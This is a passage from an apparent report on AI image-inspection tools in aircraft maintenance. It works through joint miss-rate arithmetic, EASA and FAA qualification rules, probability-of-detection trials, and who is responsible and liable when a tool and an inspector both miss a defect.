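If a mark from either the inspector or the tool counts as a finding, a defect escapes only when both miss it. If their misses are independent, the inspector also misses 20% of the two defects the tool missed, an average of 0.4 defects per aircraft.

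An inspector who accepts every "clear" result leaves the two defects the tool missed in the aircraft. Two missed defects is still better than four, but if the tool misses 30%, accepting every "clear" result leaves six, which is worse than having no tool.

| Arrangement | Defects missed, tool missing 10% | Defects missed, tool missing 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector alone | 4 | 4 |
| Either mark counts, independent misses | 0.4 | 1.2 |
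| Inspector accepts every clear result | 2 | 6 |

All the results with a tool follow from one formula:

**joint miss rate = tool's miss rate × inspector's miss rate on defects the tool has cleared**

The last quantity is the hardest to determine. It is 20% if the inspector searches as carefully as before and shares no weaknesses with the tool, and 100% if the inspector accepts every clear result. Complacency and automation bias increase it. Neither the developer's tests, which measure only the tool, nor the inspector's record from before the tool arrived can establish it.

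By the same formula, a tool that misses 30% of defects improves on the inspector alone only if the inspector finds more than a third of the defects the tool missed. A tool that misses 10% would improve on this inspector even if nobody checked the unmarked images, as long as someone acted on every correct mark.

### Shared blind spots

The assumption that a person and a model miss defects independently is optimistic. A faint defect is hard for a person to see and often hard for a model to detect, and dirt or poor focus can hide damage from both.

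In the example, one of the tool's two misses might be a separation so deep that it barely shows in an infrared image. The inspector has almost no chance of finding it and still has a 20% chance of missing the other defect, so the average number missed rises from 0.4 to 1.2. If both defects are that deep, the inspector misses both, as if they had accepted the tool's clear results without looking.

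A log showing that the inspector opened every image would look the same in all these cases. It proves that the check took place, but it doesn't show whether the check could have found the defect. Using a different source of evidence helps more than adding another reader of the same image. An ultrasonic test, for example, might find a separation that leaves no trace in the infrared image, because it measures how sound travels through the material rather than how the material holds heat.

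A second AI tool may be a weaker check than it appears. If two suppliers trained their models on the same manufacturer's images, both models may lack examples of the same kind of crack. If the original inspectors overlooked some damage and labelled those images as sound, both models will have learned from those wrong labels.

### Dismissed marks

The example so far has assumed that a correct mark always leads to a finding. In practice, an inspector can dismiss a correct mark, and is more likely to do so after experiencing false alarms.

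The fuller calculation also counts defects that the tool marks correctly but the inspector wrongly dismisses. The tool that misses 10% marks 18 of the 20 defects. If the inspector dismisses a tenth of those marks, 1.8 defects escape in addition to the 0.4 that both missed, so the tool had found most of the 2.2 defects that escape.

If the inspector also accepts every clear result, the total missed is 3.8, almost as many as without the tool. Once the share of wrongly dismissed marks exceeds about 11%, the organisation is worse off than it was without the tool.

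An inspector who ignores the marks does no better. This inspector examines every image and misses 20% of the defects, whether or not the tool has marked them. That is four missed defects, the same as without the tool. The tool therefore adds nothing when the inspector works completely independently and has the final say on every mark. The figure of 0.4 depends on a rule that a mark counts even when the inspector sees nothing wrong.

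A maintenance organisation could write such a rule by requiring a different test for each marked area and allowing only that test's result to close the mark. The rule would create extra work on sound parts. In the earlier example of 1,000 images, the tool wrongly marked 50. If the inspector wrongly marks another 30, up to 80 sound areas need a second test. If that is too many, the organisation could reserve the rule for structures where a missed defect would be most dangerous.

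### EASA's principle for tool qualification

People can justify relying on a tool either by checking every output or through tool qualification, which is formal evidence that the tool is dependable enough to use without a full check of its output.

EASA wrote in its paper for the September 2026 conference that a tool may not need qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies its outputs. If an approved organisation relies on an output in a safety-related activity without such a check, it should use a tool qualified to a level that matches the risk. EASA would let each field of aviation decide which tools need qualification, using its own risk-based filter.

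Developers of aircraft software already follow a similar rule. Under DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, they must qualify a tool if it removes, shortens or automates a required step and nobody verifies its output as the standard specifies. Qualification is strictest for a tool that could put an error into the flight software. It is less strict for a checking tool that could only miss an error, but for the most critical software it becomes stricter if the developers use the tool's clean result to justify skipping another check.

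An image tool is a checking tool of this kind, since it cannot cause a crack in a frame but can fail to detect one. If hangar staff stop viewing the images it leaves unmarked, they are using its clean result to skip another check. The comparison is limited, because developers cannot trace a learned model line by line to written requirements as they can a conventional program. The model's qualification therefore has to rely much more on data and tests.

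EASA has published the principle but not detailed criteria for maintenance. Waller lists "trustworthy AI tools" as a separate strand of the agency's work for 2024 to 2027, next to its rulemaking on AI. The draft of ISO 22440 has an appendix on how to classify and qualify AI tools, according to ELISA's *AI-based Tooling* (2026), workshop slides from an open-source project on Linux in safety-critical systems. The slides also list ED-324, also known as ARP6983, a joint European and American aviation standard planned for the end of 2026. Until criteria for maintenance exist, a maintenance organisation and its authority have to agree on what "fully" and "independently" mean.

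### What full verification costs

Having an inspector check every image may remove the reason for buying the tool. At one minute per image, viewing 1,000 images takes nearly 17 hours, while viewing only the 68 that the tool marked takes just over an hour. The time saved comes entirely from the 932 images that nobody views. Because nobody checks the tool's output for those images, EASA's principle would require the tool to be qualified.

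The dilemma does not affect all outputs equally. An inspector can check a mark by looking at one place, which takes little effort compared with searching the whole structure. If a troubleshooting tool names a valve, the technician has to test that valve under the approved maintenance data anyway. The tool saves time by suggesting a good place to start, and the required test verifies the suggestion without extra work.

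When a tool finds no damage in an image, verifying the result means searching the image again. Results from tools that schedule maintenance are even harder to verify. To confirm that a floor beam has no serious corrosion, somebody must lift the floor, which is the job that the tool's low risk score was supposed to postpone.

Sampling the unmarked images can show roughly how much damage the tool misses, but it does not fully verify any one aircraft. An inspector who views a random tenth of the 932 unmarked images, and recognises damage 80% of the time, has only about a 15% chance of finding at least one of the two missed defects. Over 100 similar sets of images, though, the inspector would find about 16 of the 200 missed defects, enough to show that the tool misses some damage and to estimate roughly how much. Sampling can therefore support a qualification and warn of a decline in performance.

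An organisation can also use the tool without expecting to save time. The inspector examines every image and records a result before seeing the tool's marks, then compares the two, giving them equal weight. This takes slightly longer than inspecting without the tool, but the average number of missed defects could fall from four towards 0.4. That may be worthwhile for a primary structure, but customers expect a tool sold on faster inspections to save time. A supplier that promises to halve inspection time should be able to name the checks that the inspector will stop making and provide the evidence that replaces them.

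### Training compared with calibration

In its thermography example, EASA compares training a model on the manufacturer's data set to calibrating test equipment. The comparison draws on point M.A.608, which requires maintenance organisations to control their tools and equipment and calibrate them to an officially recognised standard.

The comparison has practical advantages. Maintenance organisations already know how to keep calibration records, and the manufacturer, which knows what damage matters, chooses the standard. Test pieces can also show that an infrared camera has lost sensitivity, regardless of which software analyses its images.

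Calibrating an ultrasonic set differs from training a model. A technician calibrates the set by adjusting a few settings until a known artificial flaw gives a known signal. The technician can then use physics to draw conclusions about flaws that are not in the test piece. If a 1 mm slot gives a clear echo, a 2 mm slot at the same depth and angle should normally give a stronger one. Training adjusts a very large number of values inside a model, and no comparable law connects the model's result on one flaw with its result on another. A model that recognises both slots may still miss a real crack, which is narrower, less regular and perhaps partly closed.

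Testing the model on images it was not trained on solves only part of this problem. EASA defines a model's ability to generalise as good performance on unseen data from the same distribution as the training data, meaning data of the same general kind. If all the training images show clean panels with machined slots, testing on new images of such panels measures generalisation in this sense, but not how well the model performs with old paint, a previous repair or a different camera.

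In EASA's example, the maintenance organisation trains the model. Ten hangars that train on the same data set could end up with ten slightly different models, because training usually involves some random choices, and evidence about one model would not fully carry over to the others. It would be simpler for the manufacturer or supplier to train and test a single model. Each hangar would then use test pieces to confirm that its own equipment works as it did in the tests, which really would resemble calibration.

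### Probability-of-detection tests

Engineers use probability-of-detection trials to measure what an inspection can find. Inspectors examine a mix of sound specimens and specimens with flaws of known sizes, without knowing which are which. The engineers record whether each flaw was found and fit a curve that shows how the chance of detection changes with flaw size. They often report the flaw size that inspectors find at least 90% of the time, with 95% statistical confidence.

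The confidence requirement makes small trials uninformative. Suppose inspectors find all 29 flaws of a given size. If the true detection rate were only 90%, the probability of a perfect score would be 0.9²⁹, or about 4.7%. Because this is below 5%, the trial supports the claim that the detection rate is at least 90%. A perfect score on 28 flaws would not. If the inspectors miss one flaw, they need to find 45 out of 46 to support the same claim.

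Each flaw has to be a separate piece of evidence. Twenty-nine photographs of one crack are closer to one test than to 29. Developers can easily overlook this when they cut many training images from a single scan.

The result helps set inspection intervals. If a crack takes 12,000 flights to grow from detectable to dangerous, inspections every 4,000 flights give technicians about three chances to find it. If each inspection misses 10% of such cracks and the misses are independent, all three inspections miss one crack in 1,000. In reality, the crack also becomes easier to see as it grows.

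Using the same model at every inspection weakens the assumption that inspections are independent. A tired inspector who overlooks a crack in March may notice it in October, or a different inspector may be on duty, but the same model will probably give a similar result for a similar image. In the worst case, the tool misses the same one in ten cracks every time, and three inspections give little more protection than one. An engineer who bases an inspection interval on the tool's average detection rate would have to allow for this.

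The usual curve also assumes that larger flaws are easier to find. This is reasonable for most physical methods, but an AI model might detect a small crack of a common shape and miss a larger one whose shape was absent from its training data. A trial of an AI tool therefore needs flaws that vary in shape, location and surface condition as well as size. Someone should also examine each missed large flaw individually, because the fitted curve can obscure it.

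Most importantly, the trial should test the inspection as the hangar will perform it. Testing the tool alone gives only the tool's miss rate, so the trial should also measure how often inspectors who see the tool's output catch defects it has wrongly cleared, which the formula requires. Such a test is expensive, because a tool that misses 10% of defects must process about 300 known defects to produce 30 misses. Few maintenance organisations have that many, so manufacturers, airlines and suppliers would probably have to pool them.

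Participants in a trial also know there are flaws to find, while an inspector on an ordinary night may see none, so the trial is likely to overstate how well people find flaws in routine work. A new version of the model needs at least a partial new trial, because an update that corrects one kind of miss can introduce another.

### European rules on AI tools

No European rule yet specifies how a maintenance organisation should qualify an AI tool. The binding requirements are the ordinary ones on approved maintenance data, equivalent equipment, calibration and the authority's approval. Several documents are meant to fill this gap.

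The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets detailed requirements for high-risk systems, which the European Commission summarises as data governance, transparency, documentation, human oversight and robustness. These requirements reach aviation indirectly, through Article 108, which amends the EU's main aviation safety law, the Basic Regulation. Under the amendment, the Commission must take the requirements into account when it writes aviation rules for AI systems that are safety components. The Act defines a safety component partly by whether its failure would endanger people, which would fit an inspection tool that misses cracks. But the definition also requires it to be a component of a product or of an AI system, and a handheld tool that stays in the hangar is not obviously part of the aircraft.

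EASA is turning the Act's requirements into aviation rules in two stages. The first, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, contains general specifications for trustworthy AI in every field of aviation. The second, another proposal, would connect those specifications to the rules for each field, including maintenance. The plan in EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness* lists the continuing airworthiness regulation, No 1321/2014, among the regulations to amend, and both CAMOs and maintenance organisations among the parties affected.

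EASA described the general framework to the trade publisher Halldale for *Navigating the Runway*. The framework would classify systems by how much authority they have and adjust the required evidence to their effect on safety. Organisations would have to define the conditions in which a system may operate, keep training data separate from test data, set measurable performance indicators, detect deviations and keep traceable records. Systems could not keep learning while in use. Developers would train updates offline and introduce them through a controlled, documented process. EASA would also initially limit how critical a function an AI system may perform.

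The ban on learning in service would prevent an image tool's model from changing between inspections without a record. An organisation could then tell which version had cleared an image and which trial results applied to that version. Performance indicators are harder to arrange. A count of confirmed marks is easy to collect but does not measure misses, so a useful indicator would need sampling or test images with known damage.

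The draft third issue of EASA's concept paper, which is guidance rather than law, adds symbolic AI (which reasons from explicit knowledge), reinforcement learning (in which software learns by trial and reward) and advanced automation. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, it also allows "shadow operations", in which a system runs on real data to build up experience. A maintenance organisation could use a shadow period to compare a tool with inspectors who work normally and can't see its output. The comparison would show which defects both missed, at least among those somebody eventually finds, but not how inspectors will behave once they can see the tool's marks.

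The same essay describes a proposed credit for AI shown to make operations safer overall. The credit could lower the required assurance level by one step, which would reduce the evidence the developer must produce, but it would never apply to the most catastrophic failures. An image tool that misses 10% of defects when inspectors miss 20% might qualify. But that would depend on how many defects the inspector and the tool miss together, since inspectors who rely on the tool may start missing defects they used to find.

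The documents had reached the following stages by early October 2026.

| Document | Status |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force since 1 August 2024, with obligations starting in phases |
| NPA 2025-07 | Published on 10 November 2025 for a three-month consultation; still a proposal in September 2026 |
| Second proposal, for each field of aviation | Planned for 2026; absent from the list of recent work in EASA's September paper |
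| Concept paper, proposed third issue | Published on 3 June 2026; comments closed on 12 August |

The second proposal is planned for publication in 2026, according to Bailey in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation*. That proposal is the document most likely to settle what maintenance organisations must do, so they cannot yet know whether a particular tool will need qualification.

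The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) further amends both the AI Act and the Basic Regulation. The Act's high-risk duties now apply from 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, later than originally planned. Neither date is itself a deadline for aviation maintenance, because that deadline depends on when the Commission adopts the aviation rules.

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants a stricter approach. It told Halldale that AI systems used in maintenance must meet the same certification standards as any other system in civil aviation. It is not entirely clear how this would apply to tools, because hangars already use ultrasonic sets and infrared cameras that no authority has certified in the way it certifies an aircraft system. They rely on calibration and procedures instead. EASA's principle provides a more precise test because it depends on what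 would catch the tool's error.

### The final decision and the human role

EASA has changed its emphasis in describing the human role. In 2024 it relied on the inspector's final decision and existing safety management to contain the risk of over-reliance. By 2026 it no longer considered having a person "in the loop" enough and called for a clear, workable human role covering training, responsibility, alerts, override and recovery.

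The two statements do not directly contradict each other, but they lead to different results for the inspector who views only the marked images and then signs. Under the 2024 reasoning, the arrangement is acceptable because a person makes the final decision. Under the 2026 principle on qualification, that decision does not verify the unmarked images, so the organisation needs a qualified tool or a different procedure. Neither statement is binding. The first comes from an illustrative example in a paper that also has a long chapter on human factors, and the second is a general principle in a conference paper.

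The later position is better. An inspector can have full authority to reject a clear result but no information to justify doing so. In the worked example, an inspector who accepts every clear result still makes the final decision, yet two defects stay in the aircraft with the better tool and six with the worse one.

### The American position

The FAA has not proposed a general set of AI specifications like EASA's. Its main published statement, the *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024), favours working out what evidence the agency needs for particular uses, gaining experience with lower-risk ones first, and leaving broader standards until later. The FAA distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in service, and expects the two to need different methods of assurance. It treats AI as a tool and warns against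 describing it as if it were a person. The roadmap does not set requirements for maintenance tools.

American maintenance shops therefore have to fit AI tools into the existing rules. Section 43.13 requires mechanics to use any special test equipment that the manufacturer recommends, or an equivalent acceptable to the FAA. Section 145.109 requires repair stations to calibrate the test and inspection equipment they use for airworthiness decisions to a standard acceptable to the FAA. Under both rules, the FAA may ask for a probability-of-detection trial before it accepts an image tool as equivalent, but neither specifies how many flaws the trial should include or whether inspectors must take part.

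American rules for required inspections are stricter about who inspects than about what the inspector examines. The inspector must be a trained, qualified and authorised person who did not do the work, so software cannot fill the role. An airline that wants the inspection to also verify an AI tool must state in its manual that the inspector examines the part or the raw image before seeing the tool's result.

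## Responsibility, accountability and liability

Suppose an aircraft has flown for a year with a crack that an AI tool and an inspector both missed. The question "Who was responsible?" can mean who caused the error, who had the duty to prevent it, who must explain it, who deserves blame or who has to pay, and each of these may have a different answer.

Lawyers and philosophers have long made distinctions like these. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) starts from a 1968 list of senses of responsibility by the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart, which includes causing an outcome, having a role and being liable. The table applies five senses to maintenance.

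| Sense | Meaning | Who it might be after a missed crack |
|---|---|---|
| Causation | Contributing to the error by an act or omission | The developer who trained the model on too few cracks, and the inspector who accepted its result |
| Responsibility | Having a duty, attached to a role, to see that a task is done properly | The inspector, for the inspection; the maintenance organisation, for equipment and procedures |
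| Accountability | Having to explain a decision and answer for it | The inspector to the employer, and the employer to the aviation authority |
| Blame | Deserving criticism for something one could and should have done differently | Perhaps a manager who knew of poor test results and kept quiet |
| Liability | Having a legal duty to pay compensation or bear a penalty | The airline, and possibly the tool's supplier |

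A mechanic who fits a pump with a hidden manufacturing flaw helps cause its failure but deserves no blame. An airline that was not at fault must still compensate passengers for death or injury in an accident, up to a set limit, under the Montreal Convention, the main treaty on international air travel.

### The signature argument

Many people in aviation reason that using an AI tool does not change who is responsible, because the person who signs for maintenance is responsible for the certified work and an AI tool cannot sign. The title of an Aviation Week opinion piece, *AI Cannot Replace Human Responsibility In Aviation*, expresses a similar conclusion, and the European Cockpit Association told Halldale that human operators must keep "ultimate responsibility always".

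Maintenance rules allow only authorised people and organisations to sign for maintenance, so an AI tool cannot. More generally, *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) explains that an AI system cannot be legally responsible because it lacks legal personhood, intent or capacity.

The argument also has a practical merit, because under it every certified job has a named person who must be satisfied before the aircraft flies. If using a tool reduced that person's duty, every new tool would weaken the inspection, and the technicians who had inspected least would benefit most from saying "the software cleared it". Technicians who know in advance that the tool is no excuse have a reason to inspect properly. The accountability experiments described earlier give this some support, at least for people who expect to explain how they reached a decision.

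Keeping responsibility with the engineer who signs for the work protects that engineer. A manager who wants the aircraft back in service cannot argue that the AI tool has taken responsibility, so the engineer can still refuse to sign. The rule also fits existing practice, since engineers have long signed for work done with instruments they did not build, such as torque wrenches and ultrasonic test sets.

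These are good reasons to keep the signer's duty in place, but they do not show that the signer deserves the blame for every error or that nobody else has a duty.

### Testing the argument

The signer is responsible only for what the signature covers, and may never have seen the image the tool analysed. The maintenance organisation must itself provide suitable equipment, current data and enough staff, and an employee's signature does not relieve it of these duties.

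When a planner postpones an inspection because of a low corrosion score, no one signs for the decision. The CAMO still has a duty to plan maintenance properly, but the signature argument cannot establish who should answer for the postponement.

Even for certified work, an AI tool can change what each person must do. An inspector who used to search every image may now be told to examine only those the tool marks. Someone else chose the tool, tested it and wrote those instructions. These tasks are new, so the organisation has new duties even if the inspector still signs the certificate.

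The inspector's blame depends on whether it was reasonable to rely on the tool. If a technician tightens a bolt with a wrench that the employer has calibrated but that reads wrongly, the technician has done the job properly unless there was a warning sign, such as an expired calibration label. By the same standard, an inspector can reasonably rely on a clean result if the employer approved the tool for that purpose, the work instructions allow the reliance and nothing suggests an error. An inspector who skips a visual check that the instructions require cannot claim to have relied on the tool reasonably.

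The comparison with a wrench is limited because technicians do not normally need to know how to calibrate one, whereas inspectors are qualified to recognise cracks. If the raw image plainly shows a crack and the inspector was supposed to examine that image, the tool's failure to flag the crack is a weak excuse for missing it. Technicians can also use a calibration certificate to judge how far to trust a wrench. An inspector who knows that nobody has tested an AI tool in a similar way has less reason to rely on it, and an employer who supplied the tool without test results has less reason to blame the inspector for relying on it.

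### Matthias's responsibility gap

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) makes the best-known argument that learning machines upset the usual division of responsibility. It begins with the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control. Traditionally, the operator is responsible for a machine that works as specified, and the manufacturer for one that doesn't. This is fair because the operator can learn from the manual what to expect. Someone who burns down their house while using a candle properly is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible.

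A machine that learns does not fit this division, because its behaviour depends on data and experience as well as its original program. Neither the manufacturer nor the operator can fully predict what it will do. Matthias concludes that for a growing class of machine actions nobody has enough control to take responsibility. Society must either stop using such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face a responsibility gap.

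One of Matthias's examples, a neural network that looks for lung cancer in microscope images and is sometimes wrong, closely resembles a hangar's image tool. He considers having a human expert verify each diagnosis and take responsibility for it, but rejects this because the system is meant for places that have no expert. A hangar does have experts, but they may not have time to check every image. Matthias also includes cases where supervision is impossible for economic reasons. The 932 unmarked images in the earlier example would be such a case if the hangar had bought the tool so that its staff would not have to view them.

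The responsibility gap is narrower in aviation than Matthias suggests. His most persuasive examples, such as a lift system that keeps adapting to traffic in a building, learn while people are using them. EASA's proposals would prohibit this for safety-related tools. As Matthias points out, the inner workings of a fixed neural network are still hard to inspect, but its response to a given image does not change over time.

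Developers can also measure how often a fixed model misses damage. If it misses 10%, an organisation can decide whether that rate is acceptable and who should look at the images the tool leaves unmarked. Someone controls this decision and can deserve blame for making it badly. Matthias dismisses such statistics because they do not guarantee against a particular error. He is right that a 10% miss rate doesn't show which crack the tool will miss, but the organisation can make its decision without knowing that.

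If the decision to use an AI tool was sound, a crack that the tool misses may be nobody's fault. Matthias accepts that nobody is responsible when a technician on Earth loses a remote-controlled Mars vehicle in a sandstorm, and that society bears the cost through taxes and insurance, as it does for other accidents. The same outcome can be acceptable for a missed crack, provided that somebody had the duty to assess the tool and somebody compensates the victims.

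Santoni de Sio and Mecacci add that gaps in blame existed before learning machines, because large organisations divide work among so many people that it can be hard to find anyone at fault. They also identify a gap in "active responsibility", in which people who design or use AI are unaware of their duties or unmotivated to fulfil them. This second gap may matter more in maintenance than unpredictability does. A data scientist who raises an alert threshold to reduce complaints might think of the threshold as a software setting, although it determines which gearboxes technicians open.

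### Sharing responsibility or assigning it in advance

One reply to Matthias is that someone always chooses to switch the system on. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) applies this to a commander who activates an autonomous weapon that then kills the wrong person. The commander could have left it off, and so can deserve blame for the death. In aircraft maintenance, this reasoning applies mostly to the managers who introduced the tool, since a technician whose work card requires it had no such choice. Choosing to use a tool gives someone control over whether to take a risk, but whether they deserve blame depends on how reasonable that risk was.

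Another reply is that people and machines act together, with people in charge. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) sets out this view, drawing on the philosopher Sven Nyholm. An adult who directs a child in a bank robbery bears most or all of the responsibility because the adult is managing the child. Users supervise AI systems in a similar way, and developers design and supervise them, so both can be responsible for what the systems do.

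Shared responsibility suits maintenance because the supplier, the employer and the technician each control something different. But each may treat a shared duty as somebody else's, as the pairs in the cockpit experiments may have done. Dividing responsibility into percentages would encourage this, so each party should instead have a complete duty of its own, which another party's failure does not excuse. The supplier must report test results honestly, the employer must set a workable procedure, and the inspector must follow it.

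Responsibility can also be assigned before anything goes wrong. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (2022) describes a proposal by Champagne and Tonkens that a person of high enough standing could accept responsibility for the actions of autonomous weapons. Some makers of self-driving cars have similarly promised to take responsibility for accidents their vehicles cause.

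A senior manager at an airline could agree to answer for an AI tool, and the airline could agree to pay for its errors. These agreements would settle accountability and much of liability, but whether anyone deserves blame would still depend on what they knew and could have done. Volunteering to take the blame does not put the manager at fault, and it does not excuse a technician's careless check.

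### Moral crumple zones

While Matthias worried that nobody would be responsible, Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that the human operator of an automated system can be wrongly blamed for its failure, which protects the technology's reputation. She calls that operator a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in a steam generator tank, so the operators inferred it from another tank. That tank stayed full, so they misjudged the level and shut off pumps that would have helped. News coverage focused on human error, although the control room's design and poor maintenance also contributed.

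In 2018, a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The software failed to recognise her as a pedestrian, and Uber's system had disabled the car's built-in automatic braking. News coverage soon focused on the safety driver, who had been looking down. Prosecutors declined to charge Uber, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

Elish writes about how the public assigns blame, not about legal liability. Her concept also does not excuse everyone who was nearest to an accident. The Uber driver's job was to watch the road, and some technicians will have skipped a check they could easily have made. Calling someone a moral crumple zone requires first showing that they had limited control.

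Maintenance records make crumple zones likely because they identify the person who signed, but American rules do not require them to show that a tool influenced the decision. However, maintenance errors often come to light slowly, which makes crumple zones less likely by giving investigators time to look beyond the signature. Elish expects crumple zones to form soon after a highly publicised accident. When the Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the news broke nearly two years after the first overdose, and by then investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer.

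The underlying problem can exist before any accident. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) describes a "double bind" in which an operator has a role but not enough authority to control the outcome. For example, an employer might tell an inspector to verify every clean result but allow only enough time to examine the marked images. *AI Must Support, Not Replace* (de Vos, 2026) reports that European and international pilots' associations want accountability and authority to match. If engineers must answer for outcomes, they should also understand and control the systems they use. This position is not a legal rule, but it is a sound test of whether blame is fair.

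### Rulings on companies and individuals

Elish's main aviation example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots put the aircraft into a stall. American headlines emphasised the pilots' mistakes.

In May 2026, by contrast, the Paris Court of Appeal convicted Air France and Airbus of involuntary manslaughter and found them "solely and entirely responsible", according to AFP's *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash* (2026). The presiding judge said that the lower court had overlooked the chain of causes within which the pilots acted. Each company received the maximum fine of €225,000. dpa-AFX's *French Court Rules Air France And Airbus Guilty In 2009 Plane Crash* (2026) reported that both companies planned to appeal, so the ruling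 is not final.

The lower court had acquitted Air France and Airbus of the criminal charges in 2023 but found them civilly liable for compensation, according to Bir (2026) in *Air France, Airbus found guilty of manslaughter in 2009 plane crash*.

The Concorde crash of July 2000 led to the prosecution of a mechanic. A metal strip had fallen from a Continental Airlines aircraft onto a Paris runway, where it burst one of the Concorde's tyres during take-off. The crash killed 113 people. In 2010 a French court convicted Continental and the mechanic who had fitted the strip. An appeal court overturned the criminal convictions in 2012 but left Continental liable for damages.

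Airlines still face prosecution in France. ch-aviation's *French court finds Swiftair guilty of corporate manslaughter* reports the conviction of a Spanish operator over a 2014 crash. None of these cases involved an AI tool in maintenance, and criminal law differs between countries. They do show that a court may consider the responsibility of others besides the last person to act, although the families of those who died on Flight 447 waited 17 years for such a ruling.

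### Case: the tool clears a cracked part

An image tool finds no damage in a fuselage frame, but the raw image shows a crack as a faint line. The inspector signs for the inspection.

The tool's failure to detect the defect and the inspector's acceptance of its result both contributed to the error. The inspector had a duty to inspect as the instructions required and must explain what they examined. The employer must explain why it approved the tool and what it expected inspectors to do when the tool reported no defects.

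If the instructions required the inspector to examine the raw image first, and the inspector had time, the inspector deserves at least some blame for skipping that check. If the roster made the check impossible, the manager who set the roster deserves more of the blame. If a competent inspector could not have seen the line, the inspector deserves no blame. The supplier deserves blame if it exaggerated the tool's detection rate or concealed a known weakness.

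If the crack caused an accident, the airline would normally have to compensate injured passengers. It might then try to recover money from the maintenance organisation or the supplier. The inspector would be unlikely to pay personally, because most legal systems make employers liable for harm their staff negligently cause at work.

### Case: a planner accepts a mistaken postponement

A corrosion model gives a floor beam a low risk score. The planner had considered inspecting the beam at month 20, while the floor was open, but defers the inspection to month 24, as the approved programme allows. By then the corrosion is serious.

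No technician caused this or had a duty to prevent it. The planner must explain why they gave the score more weight than the easy access. But if the score was the only evidence about that beam, and the CAMO had told planners to use it, the planner may have acted reasonably. The CAMO must then answer for relying on the model and for whether it checked any low-scoring areas. The airline remains responsible for the aircraft's airworthiness.

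If the CAMO had instead extended the interval to 30 months with the authority's approval, the authority would also have to explain its decision. The CAMO would still have to keep reviewing whether the interval was safe. The supplier could answer for a faulty model, but not for a CAMO's decision to use it on an aircraft type outside the model's stated limits.

### Case: a technician dismisses a correct alert

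A health monitoring tool warns that a pump is about to fail. The technician assumes the warning is another false alarm and closes it, and the pump fails on the next flight.

When a technician wrongly dismisses a correct alert, responsibility should depend mainly on whether they carried out the test that the procedure required before closing it. Doubting the alert is not unreasonable if 49 of the last 50 such alerts were false, but a technician who skipped a ten-minute test has little excuse. If the procedure included no test, or left the decision to test to personal judgement, the employer should answer for that.

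The supplier can also be partly responsible even though its alert was correct. Too many false alarms or an unreadable display can lead a competent person to dismiss a real warning, as the S-92A accident illustrated. The airline can share responsibility too if it had known for months that technicians were closing alerts without reading them.

### Case: the assistant cites a superseded manual

A technician asks a language-model assistant for a torque value. The assistant gives a value from an old revision of the manual, and the technician uses it, leaving the bolt too loose.

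The law is clearer here than in the other three cases. Technicians must use current approved maintenance data, and the assistant's reply is not approved data. Opening the current manual would have taken a minute or two and revealed the error. A technician who could have done this and didn't has failed in a duty and deserves some blame.

The employer has a duty to keep maintenance data current, so it shares the blame if it connected the assistant to an archive of old manuals. If the assistant labelled an outdated passage as the latest revision, the supplier has to explain why. The technician also has a better excuse if the employer presented the assistant as the official way to read the manual. Responsibility for using the right data would still not pass to the software.

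### Just culture

An inspector who discovers that a tool has missed a crack can help prevent the next miss by reporting it. Fear of punishment discourages such reports, so European law limits how employers may use them. *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014) covers the reporting of safety occurrences in civil aviation. Its introductory recitals state that the information should be used to improve safety, not to attribute blame or liability.

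*Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* relies on a just culture, which it defines as one where people are not punished for actions, omissions or decisions that are "commensurate with their experience and training", but where gross negligence, wilful violations and destructive acts are not tolerated. Staff lose protection for wilful misconduct. They also lose it if they show a severe and serious disregard of an obvious risk and a profound failure to take the care evidently required, and this causes foreseeable damage or seriously compromises safety.

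Accepting a tool's clean result at the end of a night shift would rarely meet that description, since the risk that the tool will miss a defect without any warning is not obvious, and the inspector may have had no training on the tool's weaknesses. An inspector who closed hundreds of images with one click, despite a clear instruction to open each one and a recent warning about missed cracks, would come closer to meeting it.

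The exact boundary between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour is unsettled. In a Lund University thesis, *A system safety perspective of 'Gross Negligence'*, Langejan (2023) concluded that it is unrealistic to expect a single European understanding of where it lies. A declaration on just culture published by ERA (2022), the EU's railway agency, recommends that organisations' internal rules set out how to determine unacceptable behaviour and who takes part in the decision. Staff would then at least know the process in advance.

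Just culture does not remove a technician's duties or the need to explain a decision. It does not prevent victims from claiming compensation, and national criminal law still applies.

AI tools can also record how long an inspector viewed each image. The regulation protects information in occurrence reports, but it may not cover an employer's search of the tool's logs for slack inspectors. According to de Vos, the pilots' associations want a ban on using safety data for discipline without collective consent. Without such a rule, an inspector might not report a missed crack for fear of what the log contains.

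### Action against a licence

An aviation authority can act against an individual even if there has been no accident. Under point 66.B.500 of the European maintenance regulation, the authority must suspend, limit or revoke a maintenance licence if it has clear evidence of certain conduct, including negligent maintenance, falsifying records and issuing a release certificate without verifying that the work was done. In the United States, the FAA can suspend or revoke a mechanic's certificate.

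These powers existed long before AI tools, and using a tool does not exempt anyone from them. It is less clear how they apply to particular uses of a tool. An authority could argue that accepting a clean result without looking is negligent maintenance, and the technician could reply that the approved procedure allowed it.

Licence action also affects only people who hold a licence. The planner who postponed an inspection and the developer who chose the alert threshold may not have one. An authority that acts only against licences would therefore focus on the people nearest the aircraft, much as Elish warns. It can avoid this by also examining the approvals of the CAMO and the maintenance organisation.

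### The new product liability directive

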